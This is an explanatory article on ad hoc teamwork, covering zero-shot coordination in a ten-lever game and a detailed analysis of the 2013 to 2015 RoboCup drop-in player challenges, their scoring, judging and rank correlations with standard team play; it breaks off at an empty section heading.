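# Ad hoc teamwork and the drop-in player challenge: do agents that play well in their own team also play well with strangers?

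## What ad hoc teamwork is and how it was first proposed to test it

Ad hoc teamwork is a research problem in artificial intelligence and robotics. The aim is to build an agent (a robot or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them) that can work toward a shared goal with teammates it has never met, without pre-coordination. Pre-coordination means anything arranged in advance, such as shared code, joint training, fixed roles or private signals. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, add two conditions. The designer controls only one agent, often called the ego agent, and cannot change its teammates. All the agents share a common objective, though some may also have other aims, such as a striker who earns a bonus for goals.

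In 2013, the organisers of RoboCup, a yearly international robotics competition, mixed robot soccer players from different teams into new teams and scored each player individually. They called this format the drop-in player challenge. MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues (2014), in *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*, found that in the simulated leagues, players from stronger regular teams tended to do better with strangers too, though the trend was loose. It is easy to build a case where this relationship fails completely, using only two players and ten levers.

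### Why a winning team can consist of poor partners

People solve the ad hoc teamwork problem whenever they join a pick-up soccer game. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, describe a player who does so in a foreign country, shares no language with the others, and must learn about them by watching and experimenting. A good newcomer is likely to take the centre of the field if the others are weaker, or a supporting role if they are stronger. The newcomer may also kick with the left foot early on, or pass very precisely, to show the others these skills. Robot soccer teams traditionally need none of this, because one group of programmers designs all the players together and builds in "locker room agreements", which settle before the match how the robots will communicate and divide the field.

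Suppose such a team wins most of its matches. Its players may walk fast and kick straight, which are useful skills on almost any team. They may also rely on conventions, which are arbitrary agreed ways of acting or signalling that work only if partners share them. We can't tell from the match results how much each contributed, or whether the players could adapt to an unfamiliar teammate, since they have never had one in these matches.

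Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly* (2016), describe the same problem with team scores in general: often only the whole team's performance is easy to measure, which makes it hard to credit any one agent. They address this by putting the agent on many different teams and seeing how those teams do. In a recent benchmark for AI models, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), each model first attempts a task alone with all the facts in hand. Only the tasks it passes alone count toward its teamwork score, so lack of ability cannot explain a later failure in the team. This method removes skill from the comparison, but it needs tasks that one agent can do alone, which rules out a soccer match.

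### Two pairs, ten levers

Equally skilled agents can fail as partners just because their conventions differ. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) show this with a matching game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull one of ten levers at the same time, without communicating. The team gets 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing if they don't.

Say that one laboratory trains agents A1 and A2 together until both always pull lever 3. Another laboratory trains B1 and B2 together, and they settle on lever 7. The team scores are then:

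| | A2 (pulls 3) | B2 (pulls 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (pulls 3) | 1 | 0 |
| B1 (pulls 7) | 0 | 1 |

The two 1s are self-play scores. For learning agents, self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with its training partners. The two 0s are cross-play scores, which come from testing separately trained agents together. A rule such as "always pull lever 3" is a convention. Agents that score perfectly with their original partners score 0 in mixed pairs, even though pulling a lever is the only skill the game requires.

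Two laboratories could choose the same lever by luck, so the cross-play score is not always zero. With ten equal levers this happens one time in ten, which makes the expected cross-play score over many separate training runs 0.1. Mismatches are less frequent when there are fewer options. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

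Hu and colleagues then change one detail of the lever game: one of the ten levers gives a reward of only 0.9. Agents trained by ordinary self-play ignore it because the other nine give more. Two separately trained agents now choose the same lever one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. But the 0.9 lever is the only one that a player can single out without a prior agreement. Hu and colleagues propose a training method, other-play, that pairs an agent with partners for whom the interchangeable levers have been shuffled at random. Agents trained this way learn to choose the 0.9 lever. They score 0.9 both with their own training partners and with other-play agents from separate runs, while self-play agents score 1.0 with their own training partners and about 0.11 with self-play agents from separate runs.

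But one of these 0.9 agents paired with A1 scores zero every time. An agent's score with strangers depends on who the strangers are, so any test has to specify a teammate pool, the set of agents from which the ego agent's partners are drawn. The four agents in the table would make a small pool. A best response is the policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) that earns the highest expected team score with a given fixed teammate. The best response to A1 is to pull lever 3. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the partner is unknown and comes from a large pool of self-play agents, spread evenly over the nine full-value levers, an optimal ad hoc agent would choose among the nine at random. This earns only 0.11 on average in a single round, but no policy does better against that pool. Researchers still train best responses to a pool as a point of comparison. *ConventionPlay* (2026),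 for example, uses a best response to a whole population of convention-following partners as one of its baselines.

The lever game gives the players one round and no chance to learn about each other. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well under these conditions with an independently trained partner. Hu and colleagues distinguish it from ad hoc teamwork because ad hoc agents usually get to learn about their teammates while they play, and because zero-shot agents need to cooperate only with partners whose designers were also aiming at zero-shot play. Mirsky and colleagues class it as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent receives the same reward. Cross-play remains the usual test for zero-shot coordination, as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) confirms. The agents in that work have to pick the same card, and they do so by observing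 where the other's attention is directed, which a stranger can do without any earlier agreement.

With more than a handful of agents, one needs a number for how closely their order in familiar teams matches their order among strangers. A rank correlation is such a number, running from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. In Spearman's version, for *n* agents without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

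where *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. If five agents rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 at home and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 with strangers, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. It concerns order only. Every one of the five could lose half its score on leaving home, and the correlation would be the same.

### From impromptu teams to a formal challenge

Early work on the problem used robot soccer. Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, studied a single agent that joins an existing team it knows nothing about, and proposed one adaptive and one predictive technique for fitting in. The newcomer's playbook, a stock of rehearsed team moves, differed from that of its teammates. According to Genter, Laue and Stone (2016), in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*, the teammates assigned the newcomer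 a role and reacted to it as they would to any other teammate. The newcomer learned which plays worked best over hundreds of simulated games, which is a lot of practice for an impromptu team. It also predicted the roles its teammates would take in a new play and chose a complementary role for itself.

The name "ad hoc teamwork" came five years later, from the challenge paper that Stone, Kaminka, Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein presented at AAAI, a leading artificial intelligence conference. They challenged other researchers to create an autonomous agent that collaborates efficiently and robustly with teammates it has not met before, on tasks to which each of them can contribute. They wanted such agents for practical situations, such as when rescue robots from different countries arrive at the same earthquake, or when a new program has to work with old ones that nobody can change any more.

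They also assumed that everyone wants the same outcome. In their opening example, strangers in a park run to help an injured cyclist. Nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, but they all want the cyclist to get treatment. This assumption makes the problem much easier, because the agent need not worry that a teammate will exploit it and can concentrate on what the others can do and are likely to do next. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) reports that the vast majority of existing work still makes this assumption, giving the agent and all its teammates a single common reward. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) also includes shared rewards in its description of the field.

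### The 2010 evaluation procedure

Stone and colleagues called their challenge ultimately an empirical one, and they specified how to decide which of two candidates is the better ad hoc teammate. The tester needs a domain of tasks (soccer matches against various opponents, for example), a pool of possible teammates, a way to score a team on a task, and a minimum acceptable score, written *s*min. The test then runs as follows:

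1. Sample a task from the domain.
2. Draw at random, from the pool, a team of at least two agents whose expected score on that task is *s*min or more.
3. Remove one member, also at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place, let the team perform the task, and add the score to that candidate's total. Then do the same for the second candidate, with the same task and the same remaining teammates.
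5. Repeat with new tasks and new teams, and compare the totals.

Both candidates fill the same place in the same team, so a lucky draw of teammates helps them equally. The candidates may know the domain and the pool of teammates in general terms, but not which teammates they will get. In their 2016 restatement, Barrett and colleagues average each candidate's score over the rounds and call one better only if the difference is statistically significant.

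The lever game shows how such a test can detect differences that self-play misses. Suppose all ten levers pay 1 point again, a task lasts ten rounds, the pool is A1, A2, B1 and B2, and *s*min is 10 points. Only the two original pairs qualify, so a candidate's partner is always either an A agent, which pulls 3 every time, or a B agent, which pulls 7 every time. A candidate that always pulls 3 scores 10 with the A agents and 0 with the B agents, an average of 5. A candidate that starts with 3 and then copies its partner's last pull scores 10 with the A agents and 9 with the B agents, an average of 9.5. Paired with copies of themselves, both candidates would score a perfect 10.

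If the pool also includes an agent that pulls a random lever each round, every candidate averages 1 point in ten rounds with it, and those rounds add only noise. The minimum score is meant to exclude such teammates. An agent counts as competent if, for each task, it belongs to at least one team from the pool that can reach *s*min, even if it can't manage the task alone. Barrett and colleagues give the same rationale. They note that a newcomer may fail regardless of its abilities if its teammates are too ineffective, and that screening out such teammates reduces the number of trials needed.

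The experimenter has to choose the threshold. In *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain*, Barrett, Stone and Kraus (2011) ran the first empirical study with this procedure. They used a game in which four predators must surround a moving prey on a grid. They set the threshold at catching the prey within 15 steps on average on a small grid, and kept the 12 of 41 student-written agents that met it.

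An agent can be competent in this sense without being easy to work with. A1 is fully competent, but it always pulls lever 3. The candidate's own skill also still affects the result. In soccer, a candidate may win the comparison because it runs faster than its rival, without adapting to anyone.

### One newcomer or a whole team of strangers

In the same paper, Stone and colleagues imagined pick-up games at RoboCup as a field test, and the drop-in contests later put the idea into practice. The 2010 procedure puts one newcomer into a team that already works, but in a drop-in game, according to Genter and colleagues, all ten robots on the field should ideally come from different teams. This difference matters when interpreting the contests' results. A side of five contains ten pairs of players, and in an ideal drop-in game none of these pairs has played together before. Under the 2010 procedure,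 that is true of only the four pairs that include the newcomer.

There may be no established way of playing for the newcomer to discover, because its teammates may also be trying to adapt. Adapting to each other can fail even when each agent follows a sensible rule. Copying the partner's last lever works very well with a partner that never changes, but two copiers that start on levers 3 and 7 swap levers every round and never match.

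The contestants are also each other's teammates. No minimum score screens out broken players, and two players being compared are not swapped into the same place in the same team. A robot that stands still therefore lowers its teammates' average goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded by a player's teams, averaged over the games the player was in), and only many games with changing teammates even out this bad luck.

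## The 2013 drop-in challenges in simulated soccer

RoboCup held drop-in player challenges in three leagues in 2013, one with real robots and two in simulation. Researchers could rerun the simulated games because the entrants released their programs. MacAlpine and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin did this thousands of times and compared the results with standard team play, in which one group has built or trained the whole side. They had also helped to organise the challenges and had entered their own team, UT Austin Villa.

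### The rules in 2D and 3D

In the 2D league, the players are circles on a flat field. A central server sends each player the positions of the ball and the other players, and the player responds with simple commands such as dash, kick or turn. Nobody has to program walking or vision, so teams compete mainly on coordination and strategy. In the 3D league, each player is a simulated humanoid robot with 22 joints, and its program has to control all of them. Teams therefore have to program walking, and a player that walks badly will handicap any team.

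In both leagues, each entrant supplied two field players to a game, both on the same side. A game lasted ten minutes, and the players did not know who their teammates would be. UT Austin Villa lists the line-ups of one 3D game, in which pairs from UT Austin Villa, Bahia3D, Photon, BoldHearts and RoboCanes made up the blue side and pairs from the other five entrants made up the red side. Each player therefore had eight strangers and one familiar partner on its side, which left some room for partners to coordinate in advance. For example, MacAlpine and colleagues explain in a longer version of their paper that, of UT Austin Villa's two players, only the one with the lower shirt number could step in to take a kickoff.

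The organisers also offered an optional communication protocol, described in the 3D rules from RoboCup (2013). It let teammates take turns broadcasting their team, shirt number and position, the position of the ball, when they last saw the ball, and whether they had fallen over. Although the organisers supplied working code for the protocol, only UT Austin Villa used it. Its players could compare a teammate's reports with their own observations and ignore a teammate that was often wrong, but they never received any reports.

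The 2D league had the opposite problem, because many of its teams had too much in common. Most of them had built their players on the same public program, agent2d. *ITAndroids 2D Soccer Simulation Team Description 2013* (2013) describes one such team, from Brazil. Agent2d includes formations for eleven players and assigns each player a position by shirt number. Eleven strangers running agent2d would therefore spread out into a complete formation without any ad hoc teamwork.

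To prevent this, the organisers cut the 2D game to seven a side. Each side had six drop-in field players and a standard agent2d goalkeeper. The field players received random shirt numbers from 2 to 11, so players that kept to their agent2d positions would fill six places in the formation and leave four empty. A more flexible player could notice a gap and fill it. The agent2d players still had other things in common, such as their basic routines for passing and dribbling. The published rules for the 3D game also included a common goalkeeper, but the organisers dropped it to get more goals, and the games were ten against ten.

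### How the organisers mixed the teams

The only score in both simulated leagues was average goal difference. Two entrants that always play on the same side necessarily get the same score, so the organisers required every entrant to play against every other at least once. They drew up the games with an algorithm that fills the two sides alternately, one entrant at a time. For each place, it picks the available entrant that has:

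1. played fewer games;
2. played against fewer of the entrants already on the opposing side;
3. played with fewer of the entrants already on its own side;
4. a lower maximum number of games against any one of these opponents or with any one of these teammates;
5. a lower maximum number of games against any one opponent;
6. a lower maximum number of games with any one teammate.

Each rule only breaks ties left by the rules above it, and the algorithm breaks any remaining tie at random. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best option for the current place without looking ahead. It adds games until every entrant has faced every other.

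Ten teams entered the 3D challenge, exactly enough to fill both sides, so all of them played in every game and the first rule had no effect. Suppose the algorithm is setting up the second game and has just put entrant X on one side. The second rule favours entrants that have not yet played against X, so the algorithm fills the first place on the other side with one of X's four teammates from the first game.

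The 3D challenge had ten entrants and needed only four games for every pair to meet as opponents, the smallest possible number. Each game puts an entrant on one of two sides, so three games allow only eight different sequences of sides. At least two of the ten entrants would therefore have been on the same side in all three games. The 2D challenge had nine entrants, six of which played in each game, and took seven games.

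### Replaying the contests

Four or seven games are enough to separate the entrants' scores, but too few to show which players are better. After the event, MacAlpine and colleagues used the released programs to play every possible combination of entrants. In 2D, each side has players from three of the nine entrants, which allows

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{9}{3}\binom{6}{3} = 840$$

different games. In 3D, five of the ten entrants play the other five, which allows 126. The researchers played each combination five times, for a total of 4,200 games in 2D and 630 in 3D.

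The 2D results are below, with average goal differences in brackets. The last column ranks the same entrants' standard teams by how well they did against UT Austin Villa's standard team.

| 2D entrant | Drop-in rank at the event | Drop-in rank in the replays | Standard team rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCPerspolis | 1 (2.40) | 1 (3.025) | 4 |
| Yushan | 2 (2.25) | 2 (2.583) | 3 |
| AUTMasterminds | 9 (−2.80) | 3 (1.711) | 2 |
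| UT Austin Villa | 5 (0.25) | 4 (1.659) | 8 |
| ITAndroids | 3 (2.00) | 5 (1.379) | 7 |
| Axiom | 4 (1.20) | 6 (1.315) | 5 |
| HfutEngine | 6 (−0.20) | 7 (−2.076) | 9 |
| FCPortugal | 8 (−2.20) | 8 (−3.379) | 6 |
| WrightEagle | 7 (−1.60) | 9 (−6.218) | 1 |

AUTMasterminds rose from last place to third. The 3D replays changed the order even more:

| 3D entrant | Drop-in rank at the event | Drop-in rank in the replays | Standard team rank |
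|---|---|---|---|
| FCPortugal | joint 2 (0.75) | 1 (1.159) | 2 |
| UT Austin Villa | joint 7 (−0.75) | 2 (0.784) | 1 |
| magmaOffenburg | 5 (0.25) | 3 (0.254) | 5 |
| BoldHearts | 1 (1.50) | 4 (0.178) | 6 |
| Apollo3D | joint 2 (0.75) | 5 (0.159) | 3 |
| RoboCanes | 6 (−0.50) | 6 (−0.286) | 7 |
| Bahia3D | joint 2 (0.75) | 7 (−0.378) | 10 |
| Photon | joint 7 (−0.75) | 8 (−0.425) | 8 |
| SEUJolly | joint 7 (−0.75) | 9 (−0.613) | 4 |
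| L3MSIM | 10 (−1.25) | 10 (−0.832) | 9 |

UT Austin Villa went from joint seventh to second, and the winner at the event, BoldHearts, fell to fourth.

The order of some closely ranked teams remains uncertain even after the replays. The standard error, the typical sampling error of an average, is about 0.15 goals for the 2D scores and 0.07 for the 3D scores. AUTMasterminds is therefore clearly better than seventh place, but its lead of 0.05 goals over UT Austin Villa is too small to show which team is better. The differences between third, fourth and fifth place in 3D are also too small to settle their order. MacAlpine and colleagues also warn that they used different machines from those at RoboCup, and that some programs may have behaved differently on them.

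### Do better standard teams supply better drop-in players?

To answer this, the researchers also needed a reliable ranking of the standard teams. RoboCup's main tournament has too few games for that. For example, Apollo3D beat UT Austin Villa 1–0 in the 2013 3D final, according to RoboCup's *Soccer Simulation* (2013). When MacAlpine and colleagues ran the two teams' programs against each other at least 100 times, Apollo3D lost by an average of 0.70 goals. They therefore ranked all the standard teams by their average result against UT Austin Villa, over 1,000 games per opponent in 2D and at least 100 in 3D. This removes most of the luck, but a team's rank can still depend on how well its style suits this one opponent. They could not run FCPortugal's 2D program, so they used the team's tournament rank.

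MacAlpine and colleagues then split the drop-in ranking into top and bottom halves and averaged each half's standard ranks, where a lower number means a stronger standard team. In 3D, the averages were 3.4 for the top half and 7.6 for the bottom half. In 2D, they left out WrightEagle and got 4.25 and 6.75. Including WrightEagle in the bottom half lowers that half's average to 5.6 and shrinks the gap from 2.5 places to 1.35.

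Comparing halves ignores the order within each half, so the next table gives Spearman rank correlations, which use the whole order. The values are calculated here from the ranks in the two earlier tables.

| Drop-in replays compared with standard team rank | Number of entrants | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2D, all entrants | 9 | 0.13 |
| 2D, without WrightEagle | 8 | 0.62 |
| 3D, all entrants | 10 | 0.70 |

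With so few entrants, unrelated rankings sometimes look similar by chance. Random orderings of eight entrants would give a rank correlation of 0.62 or more about 6 times in 100, and random orderings of ten would give 0.70 or more between 1 and 2 times in 100. So the 3D relationship is fairly convincing, while the 2D one is suggestive at best, even without WrightEagle.

The correlations also depend on which standard ranking is used. With the places from the main tournament, the 3D correlation falls to 0.58, which *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges* (MacAlpine and Stone, 2017) also reports for that year. The 2D correlation falls to 0.02 with all nine entrants and to 0.45 without WrightEagle.

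In 3D, the strength of a player's standard team predicted its ranking in the replays better than the drop-in contest did. The contest had four games, and its ranking had a correlation of only 0.54 with the ranking in the replays. Many standard games would therefore have been a better test in 2013 of which 3D players were good with strangers.

Despite a correlation of 0.70, some teams ranked very differently with strangers than in standard play. SEUJolly ranked fourth in standard 3D play but ninth of ten with strangers. UT Austin Villa's 2D team rose from eighth in standard play to fourth with strangers.

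### The best team with the worst players

WrightEagle, from the University of Science and Technology of China, won the 2D main tournament in 2013. Its standard team beat UT Austin Villa's by an average of 6.5 goals, the best result of any entrant. But its players came last in the drop-in challenge, where they played with strangers and had an average goal difference of −6.2.

MacAlpine and colleagues report in the longer version that WrightEagle's players often stood still and stopped going after the ball. They call this a bug there, but in a shorter summary they describe it more cautiously as odd behaviour on their own system. They do not identify the cause. *WrightEagle 2D Soccer Simulation Team Description 2014* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the team had its own base code, so its players may have depended on something that agent2d teammates did not provide. They may also have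 failed because they were running on an unfamiliar computer. An ad hoc teamwork test should detect the first kind of failure, but the second has little to do with teamwork.

This makes it hard to say which 2D correlation is right. Leaving WrightEagle out is reasonable if the question is about players that work properly, but FCPortugal and HfutEngine also had technical failures, with players that often crashed and lost their connection to the server. MacAlpine and colleagues kept both in the comparison, where they support the trend because their standard teams were also weak. Without all three faulty entrants, the correlation among the remaining six is 0.54, and a correlation at least that high would often arise by chance with so few entrants.

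WrightEagle's frozen players also affected everyone else's scores, since they took part in two thirds of the 2D replays. The figure of 0.62 leaves WrightEagle out of the ranking, but the other teams' scores still include the games its players were in. Teammates kept passing to the frozen players, and opponents then easily took the ball. A player that crashed and disappeared did less damage, because nobody could pass to it. MacAlpine and colleagues conclude that drop-in players need to judge their teammates' skills and learn, for example, not to pass to one that doesn't move.

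### What average goal difference rewards

MacAlpine and colleagues also changed their own players and ran the replays again to see which parts of their strategy mattered. UT Austin Villa's normal 3D player goes to the ball if it is the closest on its team and dribbles or kicks toward the opponents' goal. Otherwise it waits two metres behind the ball. Before a kickoff, players can teleport to any point in their own half. If no teammate has gone to the ball, one of UT Austin Villa's players teleports there and takes the kick.

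| UT Austin Villa's 3D player | Average goal difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Only dribbles, never kicks | 1.370 | 0.064 |
| Normal version | 0.784 | 0.065 |
| Does not step in to take the kickoff | 0.676 | 0.065 |
| Chooses its role dynamically | 0.568 | 0.071 |

The dribbling version gained almost 0.6 goals per game, far more than chance would explain. Its score is higher than the 1.159 with which FCPortugal won the replays. Stepping in for the kickoff seems to help a little, but the difference of 0.11 is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.09.

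MacAlpine and colleagues attribute the dribbling result to their player's skill. UT Austin Villa had won the 3D world championship in 2011 and 2012 and come second in 2013, so its players were probably better with the ball than most of their drop-in teammates. A kick may send the ball to a weaker player, who may lose it. The score depends only on goals, and avoiding passes was the easiest way to get more of them.

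The dribbling player does not take into account how good its teammates are. Keeping the ball could be called good ad hoc teamwork in a weak team, where a strong newcomer should take on more of the work, but the player would do the same among better players, where this would probably worsen the goal difference. Average goal difference cannot show whether a player has recognised weak teammates or never passes to anyone. Dribbling may also have been the better choice for this player in any team, because kicking had brought UT Austin Villa's standard team no benefit in 2011 or 2012. Testing both versions in a standard team as well would show how much of the gain came from playing with strangers.

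The researchers tested a more adaptive behaviour in 2D. UT Austin Villa's 2D players choose their positions dynamically, so among strangers they tend to take positions with nobody nearby. Most other entrants' players kept fixed positions. In the replays, the dynamic version scored 1.659 and a version with fixed positions scored 1.473. Each score has a standard error of about 0.15. The difference of 0.19 may well be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.22 if the two sets of games are independent.

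In 3D, choosing roles dynamically lowered the score by 0.22, a little over twice the standard error of that difference. MacAlpine and colleagues conclude on a conference poster that dynamic roles help when players are equally skilled, as in 2D, and hurt when their skills differ widely, as in 3D. They reason that a much stronger player should go after the ball rather than take whatever role is free. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence from 2D is weak, and the two leagues differ in many ways besides the range of skill.

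### How later papers describe the result

MacAlpine and colleagues write in their 2014 paper that there is "not a direct correlation" between the drop-in and standard rankings in 2D, but that agents that are better at standard soccer tend to be better drop-in players too. They left WrightEagle out of the 2D averages. In 3D, they again report a trend but no strong correlation.

In *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League*, a later review, Prokopenko, Wang and colleagues (2017) quote only the part about the trend and state that it appeared in all the leagues. This is correct, since the contest with real robots had a similar outcome. But they leave out the first half of the sentence, which denies a direct correlation, and do not mention that the 2D average excludes the league's champion, WrightEagle. Elsewhere in the review, they use WrightEagle's 2015 program as a benchmark for the other teams.

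In the same year, MacAlpine and Stone made a stronger claim than the 2014 paper. They described a "high correlation" between drop-in and standard results across the challenges held since 2013, and suspected that individual skill affects the ranking more than teamwork does when the score is average goal difference.

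## Drop-in soccer with real robots and human judges

The simulated contests of 2013 became informative only when researchers replayed them thousands of times, which was impossible with real robots. A single drop-in game at RoboCup needed up to ten robots from different teams, four referees and three to six judges, so people from as many as 18 teams had to attend. Because luck would decide much of the goal difference over so few games, the organisers also asked human judges to score each robot's teamwork.

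These contests took place in the Standard Platform League, where every team uses the same small humanoid robot, the Nao, and may not modify it. Teams therefore compete only on software, and some have written much better programs for walking and kicking than others. In a normal game, two sides of five robots play two ten-minute halves on a nine-by-six-metre field. The robots play without human control and exchange messages with their teammates over a wireless network.

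### From six entrants to 27

Genter and colleagues, who helped to run the contests, give these figures:

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 6 | 25 registered, 23 took part | 27 |
| Games | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Different teammates per entrant | 4–5 | 18–22 | 21–26 |

In 2013, the contest was optional, and the organisers announced it at such short notice that many teams had no time to adapt their programs to playing with strangers. Only six teams entered, too few to fill the ten places with one robot each, so a side could include two robots from the same team. In 2014 and 2015, the league made the contest compulsory, and all ten robots in a game came from different teams. A team that did very well was guaranteed a place in the next year's main tournament, and one that did very badly could lose its early qualification.

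To keep teams from coordinating in advance, the organisers at first published only the times of the games. They announced the line-ups between 30 minutes and a few hours before each match and told the teams not to make arrangements. They also removed the fixed goalkeeper. The first robot to enter its own penalty area got the goalkeeper's privileges, such as handling the ball, so the robots had to settle among themselves which one would take that role.

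The same greedy algorithm as in the 3D simulation chose the line-ups for 2014 and 2015. In 2014, it needed 27 games to make every robot a teammate of every other, but there was time for only 15. Fifteen games were far too few for reliable goal differences. The organisers of the 3D simulation contest found in 2014 that the scores settled only after they had played about half of all possible line-ups. Twenty-five robots can form more than 400 million different five-a-side games, so even 1% of them would have meant more than four million games.

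### A common message format

The league provided a common message format and extended it each year. At first it covered much the same facts as the protocol in the 3D simulation, such as the positions of the robot and the ball. From 2014, messages also included the robot's walking destination, shooting target and intended role. The 2015 version added the robot's walking speed, its longest kick, its confidence in its position and suggested roles for its teammates.

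Using the format was optional in 2013. The organisers made it mandatory in 2014 but did not check whether teams complied, and many did not. One team, MiPal, never implemented it, and other robots left fields empty or sent wrong data. Genter and colleagues suspect that several teams had faulty versions that worked well enough among their own robots and failed only with unfamiliar teammates. Such a team would have had little reason to fix the fault, because it harmed other teams' robots.

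In 2015, a program monitored the robots' messages during play. A robot that sent fewer than 20 messages a minute, or left required fields blank, had to stay off the field until it met both requirements. This penalized the team whose robot failed to communicate, and teams then complied. The program could check that a robot reported a position, but not whether the position was correct.

### How the judges scored, and what went wrong

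In 2013, the same three judges watched all four games and gave each robot between 0 and 10 points for teamwork. The organisers told them to disregard individual skill, so a clumsy robot could still get full marks. Goals were supposed to count as much as the judges' scores. To put the two on a similar scale, the organisers multiplied every robot's average goal difference by the same factor, chosen so that the best robot got 10.

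The scaling set the top goal score at 10 but set no minimum. The winner, B-Human from Bremen, averaged 1.17 goals and got 10 points, while Berlin United averaged −1.29 and got −11.03. Goal scores therefore covered a range of 21 points. The judges' averages covered just over 3, from 3.38 to 6.67, so goals accounted for most of the difference between the robots' totals. Stretching both scores to the same range still leaves the six teams in the same order.

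The 2014 contest had six judges per game, three watching each side, and they swapped sides at half-time. Judges could give up to 4 points for a well-chosen pass and up to 3 for receiving one, and they took off 2 for pushing a teammate. At the end of each half, they added between −10 and 10 points for general participation. A robot that never left the sideline got −20 for that half. This time, the organisers scaled the judges' scores and the goal scores separately, setting the best average at 100 and the worst at 0, and then added the two.

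UTH-CAR, a robot from Mexico, distorted this calculation because it missed most of its games. Its average score from the judges was −15.6, and the next lowest was −8.0. UTH-CAR's average set the zero point, so 21 of the other 22 robots got more than 54 points, and the differences between them shrank. The main tournament's champion, rUNSWift from the University of New South Wales, came second with the judges but only ninth overall. Leaving out UTH-CAR and rescaling the judges' scores moves rUNSWift up to fifth.

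UTH-CAR had a better goal difference than five other entrants because each robot was given the result of every game on its schedule, whether or not it played. Even for robots that do play, Genter, Laue and Stone consider average goal difference a good measure of how well a robot plays, given enough games, but not necessarily of how good a teammate it is (*Benchmarking Robot Cooperation without Pre-Coordination in the RoboCup Standard Platform League*).

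For 2015, the organisers replaced goal difference with 2 points for a win, 1 for a draw, 0 for a loss and −2 for not turning up. A head judge supervised four others, who used simpler criteria. They gave or deducted up to 4 points for good or bad team play, and rated positioning and participation at 0, 5 or 10, with 5 as the normal score. To stop absent robots from distorting the scale again, the organisers set its zero point at the lowest non-negative score. Judging could contribute up to 200 points to the total, compared with 100 for match results.

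The judges had even more influence than intended. Genter and colleagues point out that B-Human came second with half as many result points as the winner, HTWK from Leipzig, and that HULKs came sixth despite having the second-best results. Both teams would have finished in the same places if judges and results had counted equally, so these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The weighting mattered more for the champion, now playing as UNSW Australia, which came ninth but would have come twelfth with equal weights.

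The judging was also uneven after 2013. Competing teams took turns providing the judges, and some told their judge about the assignment only shortly before the game. Judges were often unsure when to award bonus points. In 2014, they were supposed to justify some of their scores in writing but rarely did, and the organisers dropped this requirement the next year.

Judges would be unnecessary if they simply rewarded the winning side, so Genter and colleagues compared the ranking by judges' scores with the ranking by goals or results. The correlation was 0.83 in 2013, 0.36 in 2014 and 0.51 in 2015. They take the lower values as a sign that judges recognised a quality that goals do not capture. This may be true, but random error in either ranking would also lower the correlation, and both rankings had plenty of it. To separate these explanations, two independent panels would need to judge the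 same games. If the panels agreed closely with each other but not with the results, their scores would be measuring something other than the results.

### Did the best teams have the best drop-in robots?

Genter and colleagues also compared the drop-in ranking with the main tournament, which is standard team play. They used each team's place in the full tournament, with tied teams at the middle of their range. The rank correlation in Spearman's version, which first ranks the teams in the comparison among themselves, gives similar values:

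| Year | Teams in both contests | Reported correlation | Spearman's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2014 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 2015 | 19 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

In any one of these years, two unrelated rankings would reach the Spearman value by chance about 5 to 7 times in 100. Three such values in a row are much less likely to be luck, though the years are not independent because many of the same teams entered each time. Better standard teams probably tended to supply better drop-in robots, but it is harder to say how strong the tendency was.

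UChile lowers the 2014 correlation more than any other team; without it, the reported correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.46. UChile came fourth in the main tournament but 22nd of 23 in the drop-in contest. Genter and colleagues concluded from this and the poor result of MRL, another good team, that solid skills and normal game code don't guarantee success with strangers. But they also report that UChile failed to put a working robot on the field for some of its games. In 2015, UChile came fourth in the main tournament again and seventh in the drop-in contest, which fits better with a breakdown in 2014 than with a lasting inability to play with others.

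The main tournament is also a coarse measure of team strength. Only the top four teams received individual places, and the rest shared places according to the round in which they were eliminated. In 2014, eight of the 20 teams in the comparison tied for 13th place, and only one of those eight, DAInamite, reached the top nine of the drop-in contest.

Each robot played only six drop-in games in 2014. A single goal changed a robot's total by about 5 points, and fewer than 9 points separated fifth place from ninth. Chance differences of this size tend to make two rankings look less related than they are. The true relationship among the real robots could therefore be as strong as in the 3D replays, or quite weak.

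The champion's two ninth places need the same caution, since a different way of adding up the scores would have moved it to fifth in one year and twelfth in the other. In both years, though, the judges rated it more highly than its sides' results would suggest. They ranked it second in 2014, when its sides had a slightly negative goal difference, and fifth in 2015, when its sides earned one point from seven games. It may have had unlucky line-ups, or it may have deferred too much to its teammates. In RoboCup Standard Platform League's *2016 Drop-in Player Strategies* (2016), a collection of short descriptions by the teams, UNSW Australia explains that its robot stood still when it saw a teammate closer to the ball. If it did the same in 2015, it often left the ball to a weaker player.

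### Why teams ignored their teammates' messages

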